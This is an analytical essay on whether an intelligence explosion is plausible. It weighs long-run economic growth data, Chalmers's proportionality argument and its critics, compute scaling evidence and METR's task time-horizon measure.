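These studies also share a weakness in their data. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. His early output series is therefore largely a population series, and it uses the same historical atlas of population as Kremer's, so the two results are not independent evidence.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits at least as well, and the best archaeological data conflict slightly with the hyperbolic trend.

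Roodman had tested his result against errors in the early data by raising all the uncertain estimates together, and then lowering them together. The median year only moved between 2043 and 2050, so a general tendency to guess too high or too low would make little difference. The test doesn't address Garfinkel's concern that separate errors in different centuries could create or hide an acceleration between them.

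The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of Garfinkel's criticism of the data but not his conclusion. He agreed that an error of 50 percent in the population of AD 1 would be enough to erase the apparent speed-up after that date, and that real errors could easily be larger. But people who discard bad data must fall back on their priors, which he thinks favor smooth acceleration. A theory of three separate exponential eras needs more adjustable numbers, and it fits the comparatively good data since 1500 very badly.

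In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is *proportional* to the size of the economy (B = 1), when any B above 0 is enough for the formula to reach infinity. He also conceded that growth may come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

That concession matters more for the singularity hypothesis than the choice between curves. On either account, growth rates have risen enormously since prehistory, so a further rise would have precedent. But if the rises came in two or three jumps with different causes, nobody can estimate from them how likely another jump is, or how large it would be. The poor data are a bigger problem for the defender, who needs the trend to justify a forecast, than for the skeptic, who only has to show that the trend is doubtful.

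### Nordhaus's tests

Recent data are much better, and an approaching explosion might leave traces in them. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for them in the American economy. He asks whether cheap computing can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is above 1, producers shift toward the input that keeps getting cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, labor, energy and materials limit growth however cheap computing becomes. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates in this simulation, although the pace of innovation stays constant.

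Nordhaus first examined consumption in 89 categories since 1929. Categories whose prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending, which suggests that consumers do not readily switch to goods that get cheaper. He also derived six production-side signs of an approaching singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of his work, summarizes them.

| Expected sign | Finding |
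|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It is slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It is slowing |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It is slowly shrinking |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices fall slowly, except for computers |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | It is rising, but would take about a century |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share is rising, but would take over a century |

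Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. His finding is good evidence about the economy as a whole in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could begin in a sector too small to affect national statistics. A sector that makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth in its first year, but more than three points in its sixth. Direct measurements of AI research would detect such a process much earlier than wage data would.

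### Which side the history supports

*1960* (2019), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, plots the time the world economy took to double. That time fell in a nearly straight line and was on course to reach zero in the early 21st century, but the trend broke in the 1960s. A skeptic quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 percent to 3.5 percent. He considers such a decline unprecedented and suspects that the fastest growth is behind us. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, although the data are too poor to show how similar they were to this one.

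A better reply for the defender is that the cause of the break may not apply to AI. Population growth slowed because rich people do not have more children, but an AI company can turn money into more copies of its systems, as in Bostrom's argument from hardware. A comment on *1960* likewise argues that if AI systems can copy themselves, population growth need no longer be the main constraint. The link from wealth to population growth, which broke in the 1960s, would then work again, and faster than before, since copying a program takes far less time than raising a child.

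This reply is right about the mechanism, but the defender now has to show that the copies can replace human researchers, that there is enough hardware to run them, and that more research effort still produces proportionate progress. Economic history contains no evidence on any of these, because no earlier economy had such machines. The defender can use the past to show that a feedback loop between ideas and the producers of ideas can accelerate growth, but needs other evidence that a loop involving AI copies will do so.

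History is also a poor precedent for the speed. Growth in world output has accelerated over the long run, but on Roodman's figures output doubled only between fifteen and sixteen times from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the latest doubling took 19 years. An intelligence explosion would involve ten doublings in a few years or decades. Transistor counts did double about every two years for more than four decades, but their percentage growth rate stayed roughly constant. Neither record shows growth that is both this fast and accelerating, and neither measures intelligence.

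Thorstad is therefore right that the burden of proof lies with the defenders, but long-run history makes it hard to justify a prior as low as 0.1 percent for accelerating growth alone. A very low prior is easier to defend for the full claim of ten rapid doublings in general intelligence. Past growth accelerated for long enough to support the defender against the assumption that such acceleration must be brief, but it eventually stopped accelerating, which supports the skeptic against any argument that simply extends a curve.

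## Chalmers's argument from proportional gains in design ability

Chalmers's argument rests on the claim that a more intelligent designer can create a correspondingly more intelligent machine, not on a historical trend. If this claim is true, his argument would work even if no quantity had ever grown in this way before, so the failure of past growth forecasts does not count against him.

### Three premises and a clause about defeaters

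The argument distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, which surpasses that person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. There are three premises:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

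It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Hanson objected that this conclusion is too weak to matter, because cultural development and rising IQ scores would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers answered that the timescale makes the conclusion significant. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add 90 points. That might be enough for AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

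Each premise also includes theclause "absent defeaters", meaning obstacles such as disaster and disinclination that stop intelligent systems from using their design abilities. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion trivial. If machines can't design better machines, for example, one of his premises is false.

Shortages of energy or money are harder to classify. Chalmers lists them among the defeaters, but he admits that one could equally say that a system without the resources never had the ability. The choice affects how much he and Thorstad disagree, because if the physical limits that Thorstad describes count as defeaters, Chalmers's conclusion can be true even if superintelligence never arrives. Chalmers doesn't rely on this to defend his argument, however. He notes that most feedback loops in nature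 stop for lack of resources, but he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would count as AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this evolutionary argument. Intelligence might arise on very few planets, through extraordinary luck, and everyone who considers the question would still live on one of them. Chalmers conceded in 2012 that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role. Thorstad does not contest human-level AI, so this weakness matters little to his objections.

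The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot get more intelligent children by improving the process. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible forever. Chalmers correctly replied that the second premise needs only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it.

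The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creators, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Since AI₁ is δ more intelligent than AI₀, the proportionality thesis implies that the best machine AI₁ can design is at least δ more intelligent than the best machine AI₀ can design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design a machine, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than itself. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design AI₃, and so on without end. If enough increases of δ add up to superintelligence, there will be AI++.

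### Constant gains and shrinking gains

The step can be a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, and the two give very different results. Suppose human designers have an intelligence of 100 and build a machine with an intelligence of 110. The table compares three ways the series might continue.

| Size of each further gain | Intelligence after 10 generations | Generations to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
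| 10 percent each time | 259 | 73 |
| 10 points each time | 200 | 9,990 |
| Half the previous percentage | 121 | never reached |

With gains of 10 points per generation, intelligence eventually exceeds any given level, but even at one generation a day, the thousandfold gain would take 27 years. Chalmers notes that an opponent might doubt whether fixed steps like these ever add up to superintelligence, and he suggests treating δ as a ratio to avoid this objection. The last row shows his series from the first section, in which the gains halve each time and intelligence levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level.

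As in the earlier example, if every generation takes the same time T, growth is exponential and the thousandfold gain takes 73T. If each machine also works faster in proportion to its intelligence, all the generations together take only

T + T/1.1 + T/1.1² + … = T / (1 − 1/1.1) = 11T

The thousandfold gain then comes at 10.99T. In the series with halving gains, faster work does not raise the ceiling on intelligence. Those machines are never more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original designers, so no generation takes less than about 0.82T.

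Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of machine, one value of δ, and the number of generations it takes to reach superintelligence, which he suggests might be 100. These restrictions make the thesis more plausible, but its defender still has to show that proportional gains continue through dozens of generations.

### Replacing intelligence with any self-amplifying capacity

To avoid the dispute over whether intelligence is a single property, Chalmers restates the argument for any capacity that amplifies itself. Let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount in any system that x can create. The capacity is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if humans can create a system with more of it than they have themselves, and if any two systems a and b later in the chain, with G(a) greater than G(b), satisfy

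G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

A system with 10 percent more of the capacity can create systems with at least 10 percent more of it. Programming ability is one candidate, since people can plausibly write programs that are better at programming than they are, and those programs could write better ones in turn.

An explosion in programming ability would matter little if nothing else improved with it. The argument also needs a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and that rises when G rises. The link between them can be loose, as long as a large enough increase in G will produce any given increase in H. Chalmers considers a case where a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G rises 10 percent a generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G.

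This version is better because it separates two claims that are conflated in talk of "intelligence". The first is that some skill amplifies itself, and the second is that improving this skill also improves other abilities. Chalmers calls the second claim a substantive open question. He thinks it is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, although a better designer might be able to create happier systems without being happier itself.

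The restatement still has the measurement problem. The inequality compares ratios, so it requires a scale on which "10 percent better at programming" means something. Chalmers's formal definition only requires a measure to rank systems in the right order, though he mentions that one might also require its degrees to correspond to real degrees of the capacity. Without that extra requirement, the inequality could fail on a logarithmic scale, just as the original argument does.

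### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

An intelligence explosion is different from a speed explosion, in which machines do the same work ever faster. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of engineering work. Once human-level machines do the engineering, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The whole series of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky published a well-known version of this argument in 1996 but no longer endorses it, according to Chalmers.

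Speed explosions and intelligence explosions are logically independent, but they reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines that each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The tenth generation would be complete after just under four years, and would be 1,024 times as fast as the first designers but only 2.6 times as intelligent. If speed then stopped rising, each later generation would take 17 hours, and a thousandfold gain in intelligence would be complete about six weeks later. A limit on speed is therefore little help to a skeptic who accepts constant gains of 10 percent. A more useful objection is that chip factories do not work faster just because the designers think faster.

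Speed alone might also produce many of the effects of greater intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh disagrees. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes his argument that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. Chalmers, on the other side, imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks this being would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs.

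Both examples are convincing, because speed multiplies whatever abilities a thinker already has. Thinking faster gains the dog nothing because it cannot play chess, whereas a machine with the research abilities of human scientists would gain a great deal. But the Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium and test a bomb, and faster thinking would have shortened only part of that work. The project shows how much a speed explosion might achieve in purely intellectual tasks.

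### Hutter on what would explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but thinks it leaves unclear what an explosion of *intelligence* would be. He imagines a society of machine minds in a virtual world and considers what more computing power would do for them.

If additional computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders see the same society running faster, until they can no longer follow it. If the additional power instead creates more minds, no single mind becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality. The minds get more time to think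 about each observation only if they speed up relative to their surroundings. That extra time should lead to better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much they can do with a limited amount of information.

Hutter also considers an intelligence explosion implausible when computing power is fixed, even if algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this view, which conflicts with the idea of a software intelligence explosion, one that would come from better algorithms alone on a fixed stock of chips.

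His other concern is that intelligence may have a maximum. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its expected performance across all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Taken literally, the measure rules out unlimited growth in intelligence. It also limits finite gains, since nothing can be 1,000 times as intelligent as a human on this scale unless humans score 0.001 or less. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

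A limit on a machine's intelligence score does not necessarily limit what the machine can do. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose strength I rises steadily toward perfect play at I = 1. Strength does not explode on this scale, but if it is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, it becomes infinite when play becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program at 0.999 is already almost perfect. But he adds that among very capable agents a tiny advantage might decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport. Defenders of Chalmers's argument therefore have to show that the scale leaves room for higher scores and also say what a machine could do at each point on it.

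Chalmers largely accepted this analysis. He doubted that an explosion would go unnoticed from the inside, because some processes in the machines' world would probably not speed up. In 2010 he had assumed that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, but in 2012 he agreed that the boundary between them is not easy to draw. He suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts as an increase in intelligence.

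### The comparison with Turing

Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He answers that a 10 percent increase in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next increase well above 10 percent. As evidence, he compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, but says it made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

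Thorstad points out that the remark about breakthroughs only restates the thesis, which leaves the Turing example as the only evidence. He objects that this one example might show that the thesis held at one moment in the history of computing, which skeptics can accept, but it doesn't show that the thesis will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement.

This objection succeeds. Chalmers could reply that skeptics have no observations of superhuman designers either. That is true, but it leaves the thesis unsupported. He also has two good reasons to think that progress won't get stuck just above the human level. Possible minds differ in an enormous number of ways, so a designer who can make no progress in one direction can usually try another. Designers can also leap to a distant design that looks promising, without having to improve the current one in small steps. But these reasons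 don't show that the gains stay the same size, because progress can continue while each gain is smaller than the last.

Thorstad also objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Chalmers has a partial answer, which is that the ease of the field can't explain the difference between Turing and the average person of his time, since both faced the same easy problems and only Turing solved any. If anything, the gap might be wider today, since an untrained person has even less chance of improving a modern chip.

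But an intelligence explosion requires more than good designers outperforming poor ones at the same stage. Each new machine starts where the last one stopped, with the easiest improvements already made. It could be a much better designer than its predecessor and still achieve a smaller gain. The comparison with Turing holds the difficulty of the problem constant, so Thorstad is right that it provides no evidence about what happens as the problem gets harder.

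Thorstad's remaining objection is that Chalmers's thesis is about designers who are more *intelligent*, while his example is about a difference in *design capacities*. Thorstad argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed what he did. Chalmers can use his general version of the argument to restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad replies that the example then fails for two reasons. Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything. Turing's achievements also suggest that his own design ability was far above average, so the difference was not small.

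Chalmers's best reply is to measure the difference between people by their brains instead of their achievements. Turing's brain was much like anyone else's compared with a mouse's, so a small change in the brain may have made an enormous difference to what it could design. This is plausible, but it doesn't quantify the difference. Part of the difference also came from training, since Turing had a mathematical education that most people lacked. And the thesis is a claim about ratios, but the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important can't be expressed as a ratio. The example makes it believable that ability matters a great deal in design, but it doesn't show that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence.

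If returns do diminish, Chalmers has a more modest fallback that doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis. A limited increase in intelligence, together with a large increase in speed, would still produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This argument requires fast and plentiful hardware, and it gives up the claim that intelligence itself keeps rising.

### The 2012 replies and later defenses

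The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's article. By his count, seven were wholeheartedly skeptical, and four of those never really engaged with his arguments. Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on them.

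McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine has to be more intelligent than the last by at least δ. This reply defends the argument's logic, but a definition can't guarantee that machines will be able to build such successors. Chalmers accepted that one could still question that premise.

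His complaint was also a little unfair. Uziel Awret (2012), in the symposium's *Introduction*, reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly challenges the thesis. Hutter's discussion of a maximum level of intelligence also concerns the structure of the space.

Selmer Bringsjord proposed a different limit, based on the theory of computation. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that a single class can include mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and that Bringsjord had given no reason to think humans are near the top of it. This is a good reply, because a machine could be a far better scientist without belonging to a more powerful class.

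A schoolteacher's parody of Good's argument tests the thesis better than most of the formal objections do. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested applying the argument to teaching. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain may make returns diminish. A defender can add that developers can change a machine's design, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil has, but this difference removes only one cause of diminishing returns. The parody still shows that an ability can be used to produce more of the same ability without causing an explosion.

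Thorstad took up the question that Chalmers had wanted his critics to discuss, but defenders have published few replies since 2024. Two responses to the recent philosophical criticism accept part of it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement may still change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

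*rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research. The paper distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends strong growth, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur. This approach is more promising than Chalmers's single comparison because measurements can test the model's assumptions.

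A reader challenged one of those assumptions in the comments on *rebooting the singularity*. The model assumes that the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to computing power, and that they are as good as human ones. The reader objected that two copies of one system lack the different ideas and training that two different researchers would bring. The post's author replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. If a company could copy her, every copy would be as good as Ava and could learn new things, whereas a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots.

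The disagreement is mostly about scale, and an intelligence explosion would involve very large numbers of copies. Developers could reduce the problem by training systems in different ways, although each variety would have to be trained separately. No one has measured how the output of automated researchers changes with their number, so strict proportionality at large numbers remains an assumption.

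### The thesis as an elasticity

The inequality in Chalmers's general version of the argument is a claim about an elasticity. If a designer becomes 1 percent more intelligent, the best machine it can create becomes e percent more intelligent. The proportionality thesis holds that e is at least 1 at every level of intelligence in the series.

The thesis leaves very little room for error. If e is constant, each gain is e times the previous one on a logarithmic scale. When e is below 1 and the first gain is 10 percent, the gains add up to a final level of

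1.1^(1/(1 − e))

times the starting level. The table shows how sharply the outcome changes near e = 1.

| Elasticity e | Highest level reached | Generations to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 times the start | never reached |
| 0.9 | 2.6 times | never reached |
| 0.98 | 117 times | never reached |
| 0.99 | about 13,800 times | 129 |
| 1 | no limit | 73 |
| 1.01 | no limit | 55 |

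If the first gain is 10 percent, a thousandfold increase requires an elasticity of nearly 0.99, so even mildly diminishing returns of this kind would prevent it. This supports the skeptic's case.

But defenders don't have to accept this way of measuring returns. The elasticity e compares whole machines, whereas the exponent p in the growth equation dI/dt = k·I^p compares improvements. Suppose again that designers at 100 build a machine at 110. With strict proportionality, that machine builds one at 121. If e is 0.9, the next machine is at 119.9. If instead p is 0.9, the improvement rises from 10 points to 10.9, and the next machine is at 120.9. Over further generations, the series with e = 0.9 levels off at 2.6 times the starting level, while the series with p = 0.9 reaches a thousandfold gain after a little over 100 generations.

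The two measures agree at exactly 1, where percentage gains stay constant, but lead to different conclusions below 1. The defender can therefore drop the strict proportionality thesis and still argue for superintelligence, provided improvements do not shrink too quickly as intelligence rises. Thorstad's case for diminishing returns is enough to cast doubt on the thesis as Chalmers states it, but ruling out superintelligence would also require an estimate of how quickly returns diminish.

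Neither the comparison with Turing nor the history of human design can supply such an estimate. Machines have improved enormously since the first computers, although human intelligence has changed little. The improvement must have come mainly from accumulated knowledge, better tools and more researchers, so we can learn little from it about the effect of a more intelligent designer.

AI systems allow a better test, because developers can give several generations of them the same research task, time and computing power. If an older and a newer system start from the same model, the difference between their results shows how much the designer's ability matters. If the newer system then starts from a model that already includes the easiest improvements, its result also shows how much harder the problem has become, which is just as important to whether an intelligence explosion occurs.

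## Whether more computing power yields more intelligence

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with better designers, but another argument starts with better hardware. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and AI systems have improved as they used more of it. If intelligence rose in proportion to computing power, it would grow exponentially as long as past trends continued. Thorstad objects that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

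Thorstad uses microchips as an example. The best chips held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who does say so has to define the kind of intelligence that rose this much and explain why more of it should bring a proportionate gain in design ability, or extraordinary power over the world. Thorstad concludes that if intelligence grows sublinearly with hardware, meaning less than proportionately, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster than exponential growth in hardware.

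### Two kinds of sublinear growth

That conclusion follows for some sublinear relationships but not for others. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, so that intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of hardware. Hardware has doubled 25 times since 1972, once every two years, so intelligence has risen by 25 equal steps. In this case Thorstad is right, because exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in intelligence.

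Now suppose that intelligence is proportional to the square root of hardware. This is also sublinear, because hardware has to grow fourfold for intelligence to double. But if hardware doubles every two years, intelligence doubles every four, which is still exponential growth.

| Intelligence is proportional to | Gain from 1972 to 2022 | Hardware needed for a further thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
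| hardware | 33 million-fold | 1,000 times as much |
| hardware^0.5 | 5,700-fold | 1 million times as much |
| hardware^0.1 | 5.6-fold | 10^30 times as much |
| the logarithm of hardware since 1972 | 25 equal steps | about 25,000 more doublings |

Thorstad's objection therefore needs evidence for a logarithm, or for a power so small that exponential growth would be too slow to matter.

### Evidence from five domains

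The evidence that Thorstad uses comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Thompson, Ge and Manso gathered records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each domain, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Domain | Measure of performance | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains |
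|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F lower | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

Much of this pattern comes from the tasks themselves. If each player in a chess game has ten moves to choose from, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box takes eight times as much computation.

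The evidence is much better for some domains than for others. The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019, but the protein data consist of five points, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing power was used. The oil result comes from one company. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but two had too few data points and the figures for a third looked unreliable.

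Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. For most domains these curves fit about as well as the logarithmic ones, and for Go they seem to fit better. The validity of Thorstad's inference depends on which type of curve is correct, but on these scales the difference matters little in practice. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power improves performance by 12 percent, and a thousandfold improvement requires 10^60 times the computing power.

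Hardware and algorithms also improved together, so a line fitted to hardware captures some of the benefit of better algorithms. A modern chess program running on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him. For chess the distortion may be modest, since Deep Blue's engineers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points. Any distortion means that the return to hardware alone is even lower than the table suggests.

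### Scaling laws

Board games and weather models are not general intelligence, but researchers have found a similar pattern in the neural networks behind current AI systems. Neural scaling laws describe how a network's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it:

error = a / C^b

Here C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the error by 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Thorstad points out that this falls well short of the proportionality in Chalmers's argument.

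This is correct as a statement about error, but the usual measure of error for language models is itself logarithmic. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the error falls by 11 percent, from 3 to 2.67, the model gives the correct next word about 1.4 times as much probability on average, and a correct ten-word passage about 27 times as much. The scaling law does not determine whether this counts as an improvement of 11 percent or of 27-fold.

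### What the scales can show

Elo ratings raise the same problem. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the odds that the first player wins are 10^(d/400) to 1, with a draw counting as half a win. The table applies this formula to chess programs, using the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power | Rating advantage | Odds of beating the original program | Expected score |
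|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The rating rises by equal steps, and the odds quadruple with each step. Chess programs gained about 38 points a year on average, so their odds against a fixed opponent rose by about 24 percent a year. The same progress is therefore linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds.

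The other three measures have built-in limits. A protein score of 50 can double only once, a drilling success rate cannot pass 100 percent, and a forecasting error cannot fall below zero. None of them could show sustained exponential growth, however capable the systems became, so the absence of such growth is weak evidence for Thorstad's argument. Thorstad suggests that one could use the computer scientist François Chollet's definition of intelligence, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and test it on Chollet's set of puzzles, but the percentage of puzzles solved also has a ceiling.

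A different scale does not always help the defender. One could judge weather forecasts by how far ahead they reach at a given accuracy, which has no obvious ceiling. But the return on computing power is small on this scale too. On Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, it takes about 700 times the computing power to gain two days, making a five-day forecast as accurate as a three-day one.

Winning odds are no better than ratings as a measure of intelligence. A program that wins four games for every one it loses is not four times as intelligent as its opponent in any ordinary sense. The argument for an intelligence explosion needs a scale that measures how much a machine can contribute to further AI research, or how much power it would have in the world. Exponential growth on a scale unrelated to either cannot support the argument.

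### METR's time horizon

Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure with consistent exponential growth and wrote, "So far, no plausible metrics have been provided." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since published a strong candidate, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Professionals first attempt most of the tasks, of which there are over a hundred in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of their successful attempts gives each task a length t. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

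odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives similar tasks less weight, so each task in a family of nine counts a third as much as a task on its own (METR, 2026).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

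This is the kind of exponential measure that Thorstad asked for, but it does not support hyperbolic growth. For AI models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The exponential growth also depends on the choice of scale. METR's formula has the same structure as Elo's, with the logarithm of the time horizon h in place of a player's rating. Chess federations publish ratings, which are already logarithmic, while METR publishes h itself. If METR published the logarithm of h, its graph would show roughly linear growth.

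Unlike chess odds, minutes of human work have a meaning outside the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses this to connect the horizon to AI research. If research tasks vary in length as METR's longer tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI systems take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before, with a plausible range of 30 to 73 percent. This comes much closer to the scale that the argument needs. But it assumes that length makes a research task hard for a machine, and that METR's tasks resemble real research.

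There are good reasons to doubt the resemblance. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole. The people whose completion times set the task lengths also lacked the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons for other kinds of task. Some of those estimates are rough, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume a value for β.

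The horizon may also reflect what developers choose to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the older set took humans between one and four hours. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and companies can easily buy training data for both. METR has since enlarged the set, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 to 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 then lowered some recent estimates. The long-run trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate.

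*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) objects that METR's curve describes performance without explaining it. Ord has proposed one explanation, that a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work a task involves. If the chance of failure is 1 percent per minute, the horizon is about 69 minutes, and if it is 0.1 percent, the horizon is about 690. A steady fall in the error rate would then produce a proportionate rise in the horizon. On a set of mathematical problems, a curve based on Ord's explanation ranked the models in much the same order as METR's.

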